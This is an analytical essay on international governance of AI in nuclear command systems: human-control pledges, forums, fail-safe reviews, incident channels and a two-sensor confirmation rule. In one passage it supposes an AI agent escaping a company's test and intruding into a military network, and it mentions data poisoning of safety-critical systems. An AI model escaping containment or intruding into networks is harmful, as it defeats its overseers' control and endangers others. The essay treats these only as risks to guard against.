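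In a July 2022 working paper for the NPT Review Conference, quoted by Su and colleagues, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That seems to cover warnings and advice as well as sending the order. The three also promised "a deliberate process allowing leaders sufficient time to gather information" in a crisis. Su and colleagues think the two promises imply some self-restraint in bringing AI into NC3, as well as backups against an accidental launch. No other country could block the text because the three governments were describing their own conduct.

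In February 2023 the United States published a draft declaration on military AI that contained the same promise of human control over nuclear weapons. It had removed that promise by the time it opened the declaration for other countries to endorse in November. American officials said that consultations with allies had shown a need for "much more discussion" of AI and nuclear weapons. They did not say which allies had doubts or what the doubts were. Some allies may have been reluctant to sign a promise about weapons they do not own, or they may have had a more specific objection.

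Rivalry with Russia or China cannot easily explain this deletion, since the United States was consulting its friends. The deletion supports the view that the subject is difficult in itself, even for governments that trust each other. Su and colleagues note that 58 states had endorsed the declaration, without the sentence, by November 2024. It still includes a call for senior officials to oversee "high-consequence applications" of military AI, which presumably include nuclear command.

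The sentence appeared again in September 2024, in the Blueprint for Action from the second REAIM summit, in Seoul. More than 60 countries endorsed the blueprint, but most of them have no nuclear weapons and so no nuclear decisions to control. Only four were nuclear-armed (France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and all of these except Pakistan had already written the sentence themselves. Pakistan's endorsement was a real gain, since the P5 process leaves it out. China attended the summit but did not endorse the blueprint.

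Two months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers less than the 2022 sentence because it leaves out the steps that inform the decision and carry it out. The words come from an account of the meeting rather than a treaty, but China's foreign ministry published that account, so Chinese officials cannot dismiss it as an American invention.

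China may have accepted the Lima statement because it was narrower than the blueprint. Xi may also have preferred a statement made as Biden's equal to a text that repeated the words of three Western governments, or China may have disliked something else in the blueprint. The statement required little change in Chinese policy because it mostly recorded a view that both governments already held. China had proposed in a 2021 position paper on military AI that every state set up a mechanism for holding people responsible.

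Both governments have also put human control into national policy, the United States in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and China in its 2025 white paper. Either could revise its policy on its own, which is one reason to want a joint statement as well.

### An AI dialogue and a channel for incidents

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and both governments then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical but use different names for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The Chinese statement still calls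 it AI. This difference is trivial, but it is a good reason to be careful when only one side reports an agreement.

Some people have compared the new channel to the cold war hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments that announced the new channel did not make clear which incidents would justify using it or what they would tell each other. A false missile warning caused by AI would be an obvious reason to use it, but a government might not want to admit to a rival that its warning system had failed.

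The channel seems better suited to accidents that begin outside nuclear forces. Suppose an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese military network. Chinese officers might mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack. A quick message explaining the accident could prevent that if they believed it.

The choice of negotiators also suggests that nuclear command is not the main subject. Economic officials discussed sharing information on AI risks before the summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on setting up the channel. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation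 and competition*, 2026). Treasury officials are unlikely to negotiate over missile-warning software, but their involvement may have helped the talks start because they could talk about commercial models without discussing military secrets.

At the September summit, China and the US also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications and on preventing crises between their militaries, according to China's foreign ministry, which gave few details (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Quick contact between officers on both sides might do more to prevent a nuclear accident than the AI channel, because they could ask about a missile launch or an unexplained loss of satellites whether or not AI had caused it.

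The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi urging AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. Trump agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip.

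Bessent described the agreement in more than one way. He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that both sides agreed a human must be involved in launching any major operation. A rule about any military decision could apply to a single drone strike, while a rule about major operations could leave many strikes to machines. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used, because an officer who approves whatever a program recommends is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. It may be unfair to read a television interview this closely, but no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement.

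China's state news agency, Xinhua, gives a different account. Its Russian-language report, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), says Xi stated that the two countries should coordinate more closely, prevent risks from AI and ensure that it always stays under human control. The report presents this as Xi's own position and does not mention Trump agreeing.

The same report does say that the two sides agreed on an action plan for their relationship. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) calls this a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Here, strategic stability seems to mean good relations in general, including on trade and drugs, and is not a promise about nuclear forces.

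Bessent may still have been right about what the presidents told each other. Trump could easily have agreed in conversation when Xi raised human control. But Xi had been asking for it since at least September, so China had a good reason to publicise an American agreement. Its failure to do so suggests that the presidents exchanged views without negotiating a commitment. Trump also publicly opposed international rules on AI that day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

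### The three-power declaration

President Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for an 80-minute meeting, and the three issued a joint declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which has four points. In the fourth, the three countries repeat that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and say they will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The other points are about UN reform, fuel supplies and international courts. The declaration does not mention AI or human control.

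The declaration is stronger evidence than Bessent's interview because all three governments agreed on the wording, but it promises little. The presidents set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The presidents also did not say who would attend the dialogue or which risks it would cover.

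The day before, NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear threats, had published *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026), which listed five possible results.

- All three countries would commit to human control over nuclear use and agree on senior-level channels for discussing AI and nuclear risk.
- Each would regularly carry out a fail-safe review.
- The United States and China would improve their crisis communications.
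- The same two would begin talks on notifying each other of missile tests, as Russia already does with both.
- The United States would commit to dialogues on strategic stability with Russia and with China.

The declaration contains only something like the fifth. Washington and Beijing were already discussing the third. NTI had advised modest expectations, and said a commitment to start such dialogues would be significant if the leaders also gave clear directives. The presidents made a commitment but published no directives.

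Daryl Kimball is harsher in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). He argues that a dialogue on nuclear risks is nothing new, because the three countries already talk in the P5 process. He adds that the P5's joint statement of January 2022 went further, since it also expressed a wish to make progress on disarmament. He is right about the statement's text, but the P5 process has produced little, and a meeting that three presidents have personally promised might receive more attention from their officials.

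China may have softened its position slightly. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins arms control. But China may still be raising the condition in private. Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asks China to stop building weapons, it asks whether he will cut 2,000 of his.

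The declaration oddly omits human control, which China and the United States had both affirmed in 2024 and, if Bessent is right, had just affirmed again. Russia is the most likely obstacle, since it had called similar wording unnecessary at the NPT conference six months earlier. Trump's dislike of AI rules is another possible reason. It may also be that nobody proposed the wording, as the meeting was short and apparently covered nuclear weapons at Trump's insistence.

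### Why this promise was possible

Leaders give up very little when they promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Few of them want a machine to decide whether their country fights a nuclear war, and none wants a software fault to start one. A state would keep such a promise for its own safety, even without inspectors.

The promise is also easy to make without revealing secrets. The 2022 paper calls decisions on nuclear use "sovereign", which leaves each state to organise its own chain of command.

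Vague wording also makes agreement easier. The Seoul blueprint leaves "control" open to interpretation, as Su and colleagues point out. A state that wants AI in early warning can sign alongside one that distrusts it, because neither has to say what control means at that stage. If the drafters had insisted on a definition, some states might not have signed.

Agreement is still not guaranteed. Russia has withheld a promise that would seem to require little sacrifice. France and Britain voted against a UN resolution that favorably quoted their own promise, so a government may also care about who wrote a text and what else is in it.

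### Which steps does the promise cover?

The table applies three versions of the promise to different uses of AI. The entries are interpretations, and a government could defend others.

| What the AI does | 2022 paper and REAIM blueprint: actions critical to "informing and executing" | Biden and Xi, 2024: "the decision" | Bessent's account, 2026: humans "involved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies a heat signal as a missile launch | Covered, if this step counts as critical | Not covered | Probably not covered |
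| Combines satellite and radar data into one assessment | Probably covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Ranks the options shown to a leader | Probably covered | Unclear | Covered only if a human approves nothing |
| Chooses whether to launch | Covered | Covered | Covered, though approval might be enough |
| Picks a radio route for the launch order | Covered, if critical | Not covered | Probably not covered |
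| Guides a conventional missile towards a nuclear command centre | Not covered | Not covered | A human must be involved in the attack |

Biden and Xi's version is the clearest, but it covers only one row with certainty. The 2022 version also covers earlier steps, closer to the sensors, but what counts as "critical" is open to argument. Bessent's is the only one that might apply to conventional strikes on nuclear forces. It would not have changed much for Pakistan in May 2025, though, because nobody has suggested that India's missiles were launched without a human decision.

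Even where the promise clearly applies, a government could keep it and still start a war by mistake. For example, a president might have six minutes to act when a program reports an incoming attack with 97% confidence and displays three possible responses. Officers confirm that the program is running normally, and the president chooses one of the responses. If the report is false, the president has ordered a nuclear strike on a country that did not attack, even though a person controlled the decision throughout.

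People can also trust a program too little. If software correctly identified a warning as sunlight on clouds, a frightened leader might ignore the software and fire anyway. A rule about who decides does not help with either mistake. The promise of "sufficient time" in the 2022 paper addresses the problem more directly, but later discussion has focused on keeping a human in the loop.

The promise does rule out some dangerous systems. A state would break it by building a fully automatic version of the Soviet Perimeter system, with no crew in the bunker. Such a system may be unlikely, but a government that feared losing its leaders might be tempted to build one. Each side also has a little less reason to automate if it believes the other will not.

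It is hard to get the other side to believe such a promise. In the trust dilemma described earlier, a state that believes its rival's promise of restraint does best by keeping its own (a payoff of 3 rather than 2.5). But a state that secretly planned to adopt the system would make the same promise, since it would get 2.5 if its rival believed the promise and only 0.5 if the rival adopted too. A suspicious government therefore learns very little from the promise. The promise is more useful between states that have another reason to think it sincere, such as evidence that both regard the system as dangerous.

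### What changed when talks moved

Whether governments agreed to the promise seems to depend partly on the format. Three allies made it in a paper, governments made it at a summit where each could sign or stay out, and two presidents made it when they met. It failed in the P5 process and at the NPT conference, where a single state could block it.

However, none of the successful texts needed Russia's consent, and both failures involved Russian objections or reluctance. It is therefore hard to tell whether a better format would help or whether any format works once Russia is left out. The 2023 American declaration complicates both explanations, because endorsement was voluntary and Russia's consent was not needed, yet the nuclear sentence was still dropped.

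Leaders' interest made a clearer difference in 2026. China had rejected multilateral nuclear talks as recently as April, and Russia had refused to separate nuclear risks from the war in Ukraine. In November, after Trump pressed for a meeting, both countries' presidents signed a promise of three-way dialogue that did not mention Ukraine. Either the earlier objections were less firm than they sounded, or a promise of dialogue with no date was easy enough to make despite them. Meetings between officials would help show which explanation is right.

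Leaders who can restart talks also decide what the talks cover. Trump wanted to discuss reducing nuclear arsenals and was wary of rules on AI, while Xi kept returning to human control of AI. By the end of November, the two had set up a bilateral dialogue on AI and promised another, with Putin, on nuclear risks. Neither published text includes AI in nuclear command on the agenda. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could at least put in writing what Bessent says they agreed.

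## Which forums and measures could work under these constraints?

There is probably no single best forum, because one that is good for securing political promises may be bad for technical work. Leaders can make a promise at a summit in an afternoon, but to work out how warning software might fail, officers and engineers need to meet repeatedly and trust each other to keep their discussions confidential.

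| Forum | Who is present | Secrecy it allows | Dispute that could stop it | How results could reach absent states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three great powers | The United States and China, sometimes Russia | High | Almost any quarrel between the leaders, such as one over Taiwan or Ukraine | Other states can copy a published text |
| P5 process | Five of the nine nuclear-armed states | High | Ukraine, or accusations of secret nuclear tests | Through the NPT, which does not include the other four |
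| REAIM | Governments that choose to come, companies and experts | Low | Hard to stop, but a great power can stay away | Any government can endorse the text |
| First Committee | All UN members | Low | Hard to stop, because a majority is enough | Everyone is there, but nuclear-armed states can ignore the vote |
| Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament (CEND) | Officials from over 40 states, including some nuclear-armed states outside the NPT | Fairly high | A loss of American interest | Only as ideas, since it is unlikely to agree on a text |

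The great powers can move fastest because so few people have to agree. In October 2026, during quiet talks between the United States and China about China's arsenal, CNN reported that China had proposed mutual visits to nuclear weapons laboratories. Three days later senior Chinese officials denied it, according to the Arms Control Association. CNN may have been wrong, or the leak may have forced China to deny the report. If the report was even partly right, publicity did not help the two governments, which were discussing something more sensitive than most proposals about AI.

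Talks that depend on two or three leaders may not outlast them. Perry World House doubts that cold war arms control can be adapted to three nuclear "peers". It is looking for measures on AI that both China and very different American presidents might accept, which is a sensible test for any proposal.

The P5 process adds Britain and France, but many experts think it meets too rarely and at too junior a level for the problems it faces. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network wants the five to adopt an agenda on human control, communication about incidents, and the handling of AI-generated assessments in warning systems. Disputes among the five could hinder such an agenda. In May 2026 France, Britain and the United States suggested that the P5 discuss better ways of detecting nuclear tests, but by October American accusations of secret Chinese and Russian tests had made such talks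 much less likely.

REAIM and the First Committee are harder to disrupt, but they are poor places to discuss a warning system. CEND, which the United States launched during President Trump's first term, falls in between. It brings members of the P5 together with nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, and participants don't have to agree on a final document. Su and colleagues think it could allow a frank exchange about how a crisis might escalate. Its American origins may help it with the present administration, but they leave it dependent on one government.

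In March 2025, Su and colleagues thought a new forum on AI and nuclear weapons could be valuable. By October, they had concluded that one was "not realistic" because relations between states were so poor and their technical abilities so unequal. They now see REAIM and CEND as "incubators" for ideas that the P5 or a UN body could take up later. They are probably right about a new forum, since governments would have to agree on its members before it could discuss anything, and deciding whether to include North Korea could alone take years.

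### Closed talks or open ones?

An officer is more likely to describe a near miss in a small, private meeting than in front of 190 delegations. Governments can also use small, private meetings to test an idea and drop it without embarrassment. Su and colleagues cite a good precedent, the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea. Their warships had been harassing each other, so the two navies agreed to rules for keeping clear of each other and to stop staging mock attacks. Naval officers met regularly to go through complaints. The arrangement later spread to other states when the Soviet Union signed similar agreements with Britain, West Germany and France.

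However, a captain can see whether another ship is keeping its distance, while nobody outside a command centre can see what its software is doing, so parties to the AI equivalent would begin with less evidence of each other's good faith.

Open talks include governments that closed talks would leave out. Ukraine damaged Russia's nuclear bombers without having nuclear weapons, so an understanding among the P5 about conventional attacks on nuclear forces would not cover every state able to carry out such an attack. Private understandings can also disappear when the officials who made them change jobs, whereas parliaments, journalists and other governments can quote a published text years later.

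It makes sense to divide the work between private talks and open forums. Rivals could discuss their nuclear command systems privately, while REAIM and the UN deal with AI in conventional weapons and circulate any principles the rivals are willing to publish. The open forums should not wait for the private talks, which may produce nothing.

### SIPRI's two tiers

Su and colleagues propose a lasting general principle, supported by rules for specific systems that states could revise as the technology changed. They suggest this because states have no agreed definition of AI, and a rule based on a model's technical features could soon be out of date.

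The general principle of human control over nuclear decisions would extend to all nine nuclear-armed states. Those states would then tell each other which nuclear-related systems would worry them most if combined with advanced AI. They would use those answers to work towards "red lines" for particular command or delivery systems. Coordinated national rules would cover related equipment, such as missile defences and the sensors that search for submarines. This resembles a popular proposal in UN talks on autonomous weapons to ban some and regulate the rest.

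One advantage is that states could agree on one rule and leave the others for later, which the package rule at NPT conferences does not allow.

The specific rules would be much harder to negotiate than the principle. In October 2025 Su and colleagues suggested an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as a fairly near-term goal. To stop governments from evading the ban by calling a system conventional, it might have to cover every autonomous platform able to carry a nuclear weapon. Russia would then have to give up or redesign Poseidon, its nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, and the United States would have to decide whether its B-21 bomber could ever fly without a crew. Both countries would probably ask for exceptions.

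Rules about behaviour may be easier because other states can see some violations. Su and colleagues point to two activities that such rules might address. Australia, Britain and the United States have tested AI for tracking Chinese submarines by sonar, and a Chinese radar satellite, believed to carry AI processors, has photographed the American naval base at Norfolk. Neither side is likely to stop collecting intelligence, but they might agree, for example, to keep underwater drones a certain distance from each other's submarine bases. They could build on a voluntary 2014 code for chance meetings at sea, which China, France, Russia and the United States have joined.

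In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. A simple firebreak might keep a program that drafts strike plans disconnected from the equipment that sends launch orders. States could discuss the principle without exchanging wiring diagrams, though an outsider could not confirm that the barrier existed.

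### A shared vocabulary and a list of fears

Su and colleagues see unclear terms as an obstacle to any standard. "Human in the loop" usually means a person must approve an action, while "human on the loop" means a system acts on its own but a person can stop it. In the UN's talks on autonomous weapons, Britain argues that human involvement should vary with the circumstances. The United States prefers to speak of human judgement, and Russia considers it inappropriate to discuss "forms and degrees" of involvement.

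Those talks have still produced a useful list of what states think an operator should be able to do. The list, summarised in a 2024 UN report, includes limiting a weapon's targets, changing its mission and switching it off. Diplomats could adapt it to missile warning by asking whether an officer can see each sensor's report, question the program's conclusion and continue working without the program. These questions are easier to answer than whether control is "meaningful".

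Writing a glossary would require almost no disclosure, and the P5 already have one for other nuclear terms. The main objection is that vague wording has helped governments agree, so precise definitions might expose differences they would rather ignore. A glossary would still be worth trying, partly because Russia has cited the lack of definitions as a reason for opposing commitments. If Russia then refused to help write them, other governments would have more reason to doubt that explanation.

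Su and colleagues also suggest that nuclear-armed states identify the features of AI systems they find destabilising. China might name software that tracks mobile missile launchers, for instance, and the United States might name AI-assisted attacks on its warning networks. The danger is that a state would show its rival where to invest.

Each side could limit that danger by choosing fears that its own experts have already published, as Chinese academics have published theirs about mobile launchers. The two sides could also exchange short lists simultaneously and discuss only the items on both. Neither could then tailor its list to the other's, and a shared fear would be a better basis for a rule. A public UN survey of states' concerns, which Su and colleagues also propose, would include more countries but would probably get blander answers.

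### National fail-safe reviews

A government can check its own nuclear forces for dangers without anyone's permission. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) paper *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams argues that every nuclear-armed state urgently needs periodic, independent fail-safe reviews that account for AI. NTI helped persuade Congress to order the American review, which finished in 2024, according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*.

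Williams argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before it is used. A review that covered AI would have to examine intelligence analysis and cyber operations as well as the command system, because both affect what a leader believes during a crisis. Gryazin adds that reviewers should check whether someone could corrupt the data, who is responsible for each step, and whether people can interrupt an automated process.

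Reviews also need repeating. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. The US review had ended two years earlier, so it may not have covered some systems now in use.

These reviews suit the present political situation well because they need no treaty, inspectors or agreement on definitions, and a government can keep every weakness it finds secret. Since 2023 NTI and its partners have held workshops on them with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan, but the workshops do not oblige those countries to carry out a review.

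The main objection to such reviews is that secrecy would let a government choose friendly reviewers and report that everything was fine. Other states would learn little even from an honest review unless it led to a visible change. Governments could reduce this problem by publishing who conducted the review, which kinds of system it covered and when the next one was due.

They could also share a few safety methods. Su and colleagues mention permissive action links as an example of past cooperation. These are coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the 1960s American officials described the idea publicly, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt it. The United States benefited from safer Soviet weapons and did not have to reveal its codes.

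### Testing principles and incident channels

Rivals could agree on what a careful test should include without showing each other the results. Su and colleagues propose that friendly states first set common methods for evaluating military AI and for red teaming, in which specialists try to make a system fail. Exchanges of results would come later. They also propose a norm against data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of the information that safety-critical systems learn from or use.

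Starting with allies would be quicker, but it could produce a Western standard that China and Russia did not help write and do not want to adopt. A better first step might be a short list of questions that any armed force could use. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) offers a good basis for one. It treats an application as lower-risk if the stakes are small, companies already use something similar, people have time to check the result, and success is easy to measure. Operators should also be able to isolate the program and limit the damage if it fails. Software that schedules maintenance might pass all these tests, but software that interprets a missile warning would fail at least two, because the stakes are enormous and people have very little time.

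Incident channels are for use after something goes wrong. Su and colleagues suggest adapting existing hotlines or creating separate ones for AI, and think India and Pakistan might particularly benefit. They also mention the communications link for cyber incidents that the United States and Russia agreed to set up in 2013. Gryazin recommends testing hotlines regularly, adding AI incidents to their procedures, and giving notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems. For Europe, he suggests using the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, whose members already have rules on announcing large military activities. Members could discuss AI in conventional exercises without asking about nuclear systems.

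A communication channel requires little disclosure in advance, but it works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A state could also use the channel to falsely blame a deliberate intrusion on a runaway program. It would help if states agreed in advance on what the first message should contain, such as the time, the network affected and what the sender was doing to stop the incident.

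The proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | Disclosure needed | Participants needed | Chief objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| General promise of human control | Almost none | Ideally all nine nuclear-armed states | It may forbid only what nobody wants to do |
| Rules for specific systems | Some, about which systems the rules cover | At least two rivals | Outsiders cannot check most of them |
| Shared vocabulary | Almost none | A few rivals, then anyone | Clear terms may end agreements that depend on vague ones |
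| Naming the most dangerous uses | Some, about a state's own fears | At least two rivals | It may show a rival where to invest |
| National fail-safe reviews | None to other states | One state | Nobody abroad can tell whether the review was honest |
| Common testing principles | Methods, but not results | A few states at first | A state can pass a weak test or skip a strong one |
| Incident channels | Some, but only after an incident | Two states | The other side may not answer or believe the message |

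If politics is the main constraint, governments should begin with the measures that need the fewest participants. Any nuclear-armed state could begin a fail-safe review on its own. The United States and China have already agreed to set up an incident channel, so they could next decide what it is for. Rules for specific systems could achieve the most but need the most preparation.

### A worked example: two sensors and no merging

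Suppose two rivals, each with missile-warning satellites and radars, make the same declaration:

*We will treat a ballistic missile attack as confirmed only when two kinds of sensor, relying on different physics, have each reported it. No single AI system will merge their reports before a human officer has seen each one separately.*

American officers already follow a version of the first sentence. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom (2026) judge that China has the equipment to do the same but probably has no such rule. Chinese military researchers have published several studies on combining sensor data with machine learning to identify missiles faster. Richter and Tom accept that a force can merge data and still require two sources, but officers under pressure may rely on the merged result.

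The second sentence matters because a second sensor helps only if it is independent. In the invented warning system described earlier, a second sensor raised the chance that an alarm was real from about 1% to about 99%. If a program merged the two sensors' reports, and a fault made it falsely report agreement on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years, the chance that a "confirmed" attack was real would fall to about 49%. If the fault occurred on one day in 100,000, the chance would be only 9%. No armed force could test a program long enough to rule out such a rare fault, but an officer who saw both reports might notice that the radar had detected nothing.

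The declaration would tell a rival that the state has two kinds of sensor and that a person sees both reports. Other governments can usually find large radars and warning satellites anyway. The United States would reveal very little, because it has already published much more. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 111-page American instruction on missile warning from 2011, which Hayes obtained under freedom of information law. The released version names the radars, explains their missions and discusses confirmation from two sources. Hayes argues that sharing such procedures is the least nuclear-armed states should do to avoid a nuclear war.

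China would be giving away more. Its officials might feel that the declaration confirmed American suspicions that China is preparing to fire before an enemy's warheads land. They could avoid some of this by making promises only about how they would judge a warning, not about what they would do next.

Neither side would have to disclose its sensors' weaknesses, its alarm thresholds or who receives the reports. The American instruction shows that a state can publish a procedure while blacking out such details.

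A rival could not tell whether the officer looked at both reports or just approved the program's summary. The two displays might look separate but depend on the same faulty software, and commanders could suspend the rule in a crisis. In China's case, Richter and Tom suggest looking for indirect evidence, such as separate algorithms for each kind of sensor, signs that merged results are only advisory, or political leaders discussing false alarms more. They find few of these signs today, and a government that knew what foreigners were looking for could fake some of them.

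Each side would lower its own risk of acting on a false alarm, even if the other broke its promise. The promise would also affect what armed forces buy, because engineers would have to design new displays that keep the two reports separate. A domestic auditor could test for that separation, though a foreign inspector could not. Officials from the two countries could also discuss a precise question, such as what counts as seeing a report, instead of arguing about human control in general.

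The rule has drawbacks. If each sensor detects 99% of attacks, both will detect about 98%, so the chance of missing an attack rises from 1% to about 2%. An enemy who knew the rule could also try to prevent confirmation by blinding the satellites. A state could respond by accepting a detected nuclear explosion as the second source. The United States, for example, has separate sensors for detecting nuclear explosions. But the state would then have to wait for the first warhead to land, which a country with only a few vulnerable missiles might refuse to do.

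It would not work everywhere, either. Cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat than a ballistic missile at launch, so satellites may not see them. India and Pakistan are so close together that they might not have time to wait for a second source, and neither is known to have missile-warning satellites. The American instruction also treats short-range missiles differently, with commanders accepting more false reports in return for faster warning.

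Even in the United States, the practice does not force a president to wait. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that under the launch-under-attack option, officials may alert the president when confidence in a warning is only "medium or high". The president can then order a launch before anyone has confirmed that the attack is real. The declaration would improve the advice a president receives, but the president could still ignore it.

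### Are such declarations worth having?

Some critics think these promises are empty. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, now or later. If that is right, a promise of human control mostly forbids something nobody intends to do. The ban on merging sensor reports would restrain states more, because Chinese military researchers are working on almost exactly that and American engineers want to combine warning data too. For the same reason, states would be more tempted to break it.

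Others fear false comfort. Su and colleagues quote two experts who say that commitments without benchmarks and rules provide "little more than an illusion of safety". A minister who has announced a two-sensor rule may feel less need to pay for better training. A rival might even take more risks, such as interfering with a satellite, because it trusts that one strange reading will not start a war. Governments could reduce this danger by stating plainly when the rule does not apply, although that would make the declaration less impressive.

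The complaint that declarations bind only honest states is harder to answer. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* considers international limits on AI in this field unlikely, because verifying them would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. But an honest state gives up little by following the two-sensor rule, since merging its own reports would make its own mistakes more likely without protecting it from its rival's. It also gives up little by conducting fail-safe reviews, whereas a state that broke a promise to stop tracking its rival's missile launchers could gain a real military advantage over one that kept it.

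Countries without nuclear weapons may object for a different reason. Su and colleagues report that some of their officials, speaking in private, worried that the principle of human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Su and colleagues say such doubts led the United States to drop the nuclear sentence from its 2023 declaration on military AI. A two-sensor rule would be even more open to this criticism, because it describes in detail how a state should prepare to retaliate. Two rivals could adopt it without the General Assembly's approval, and would probably find that easier than seeking it.
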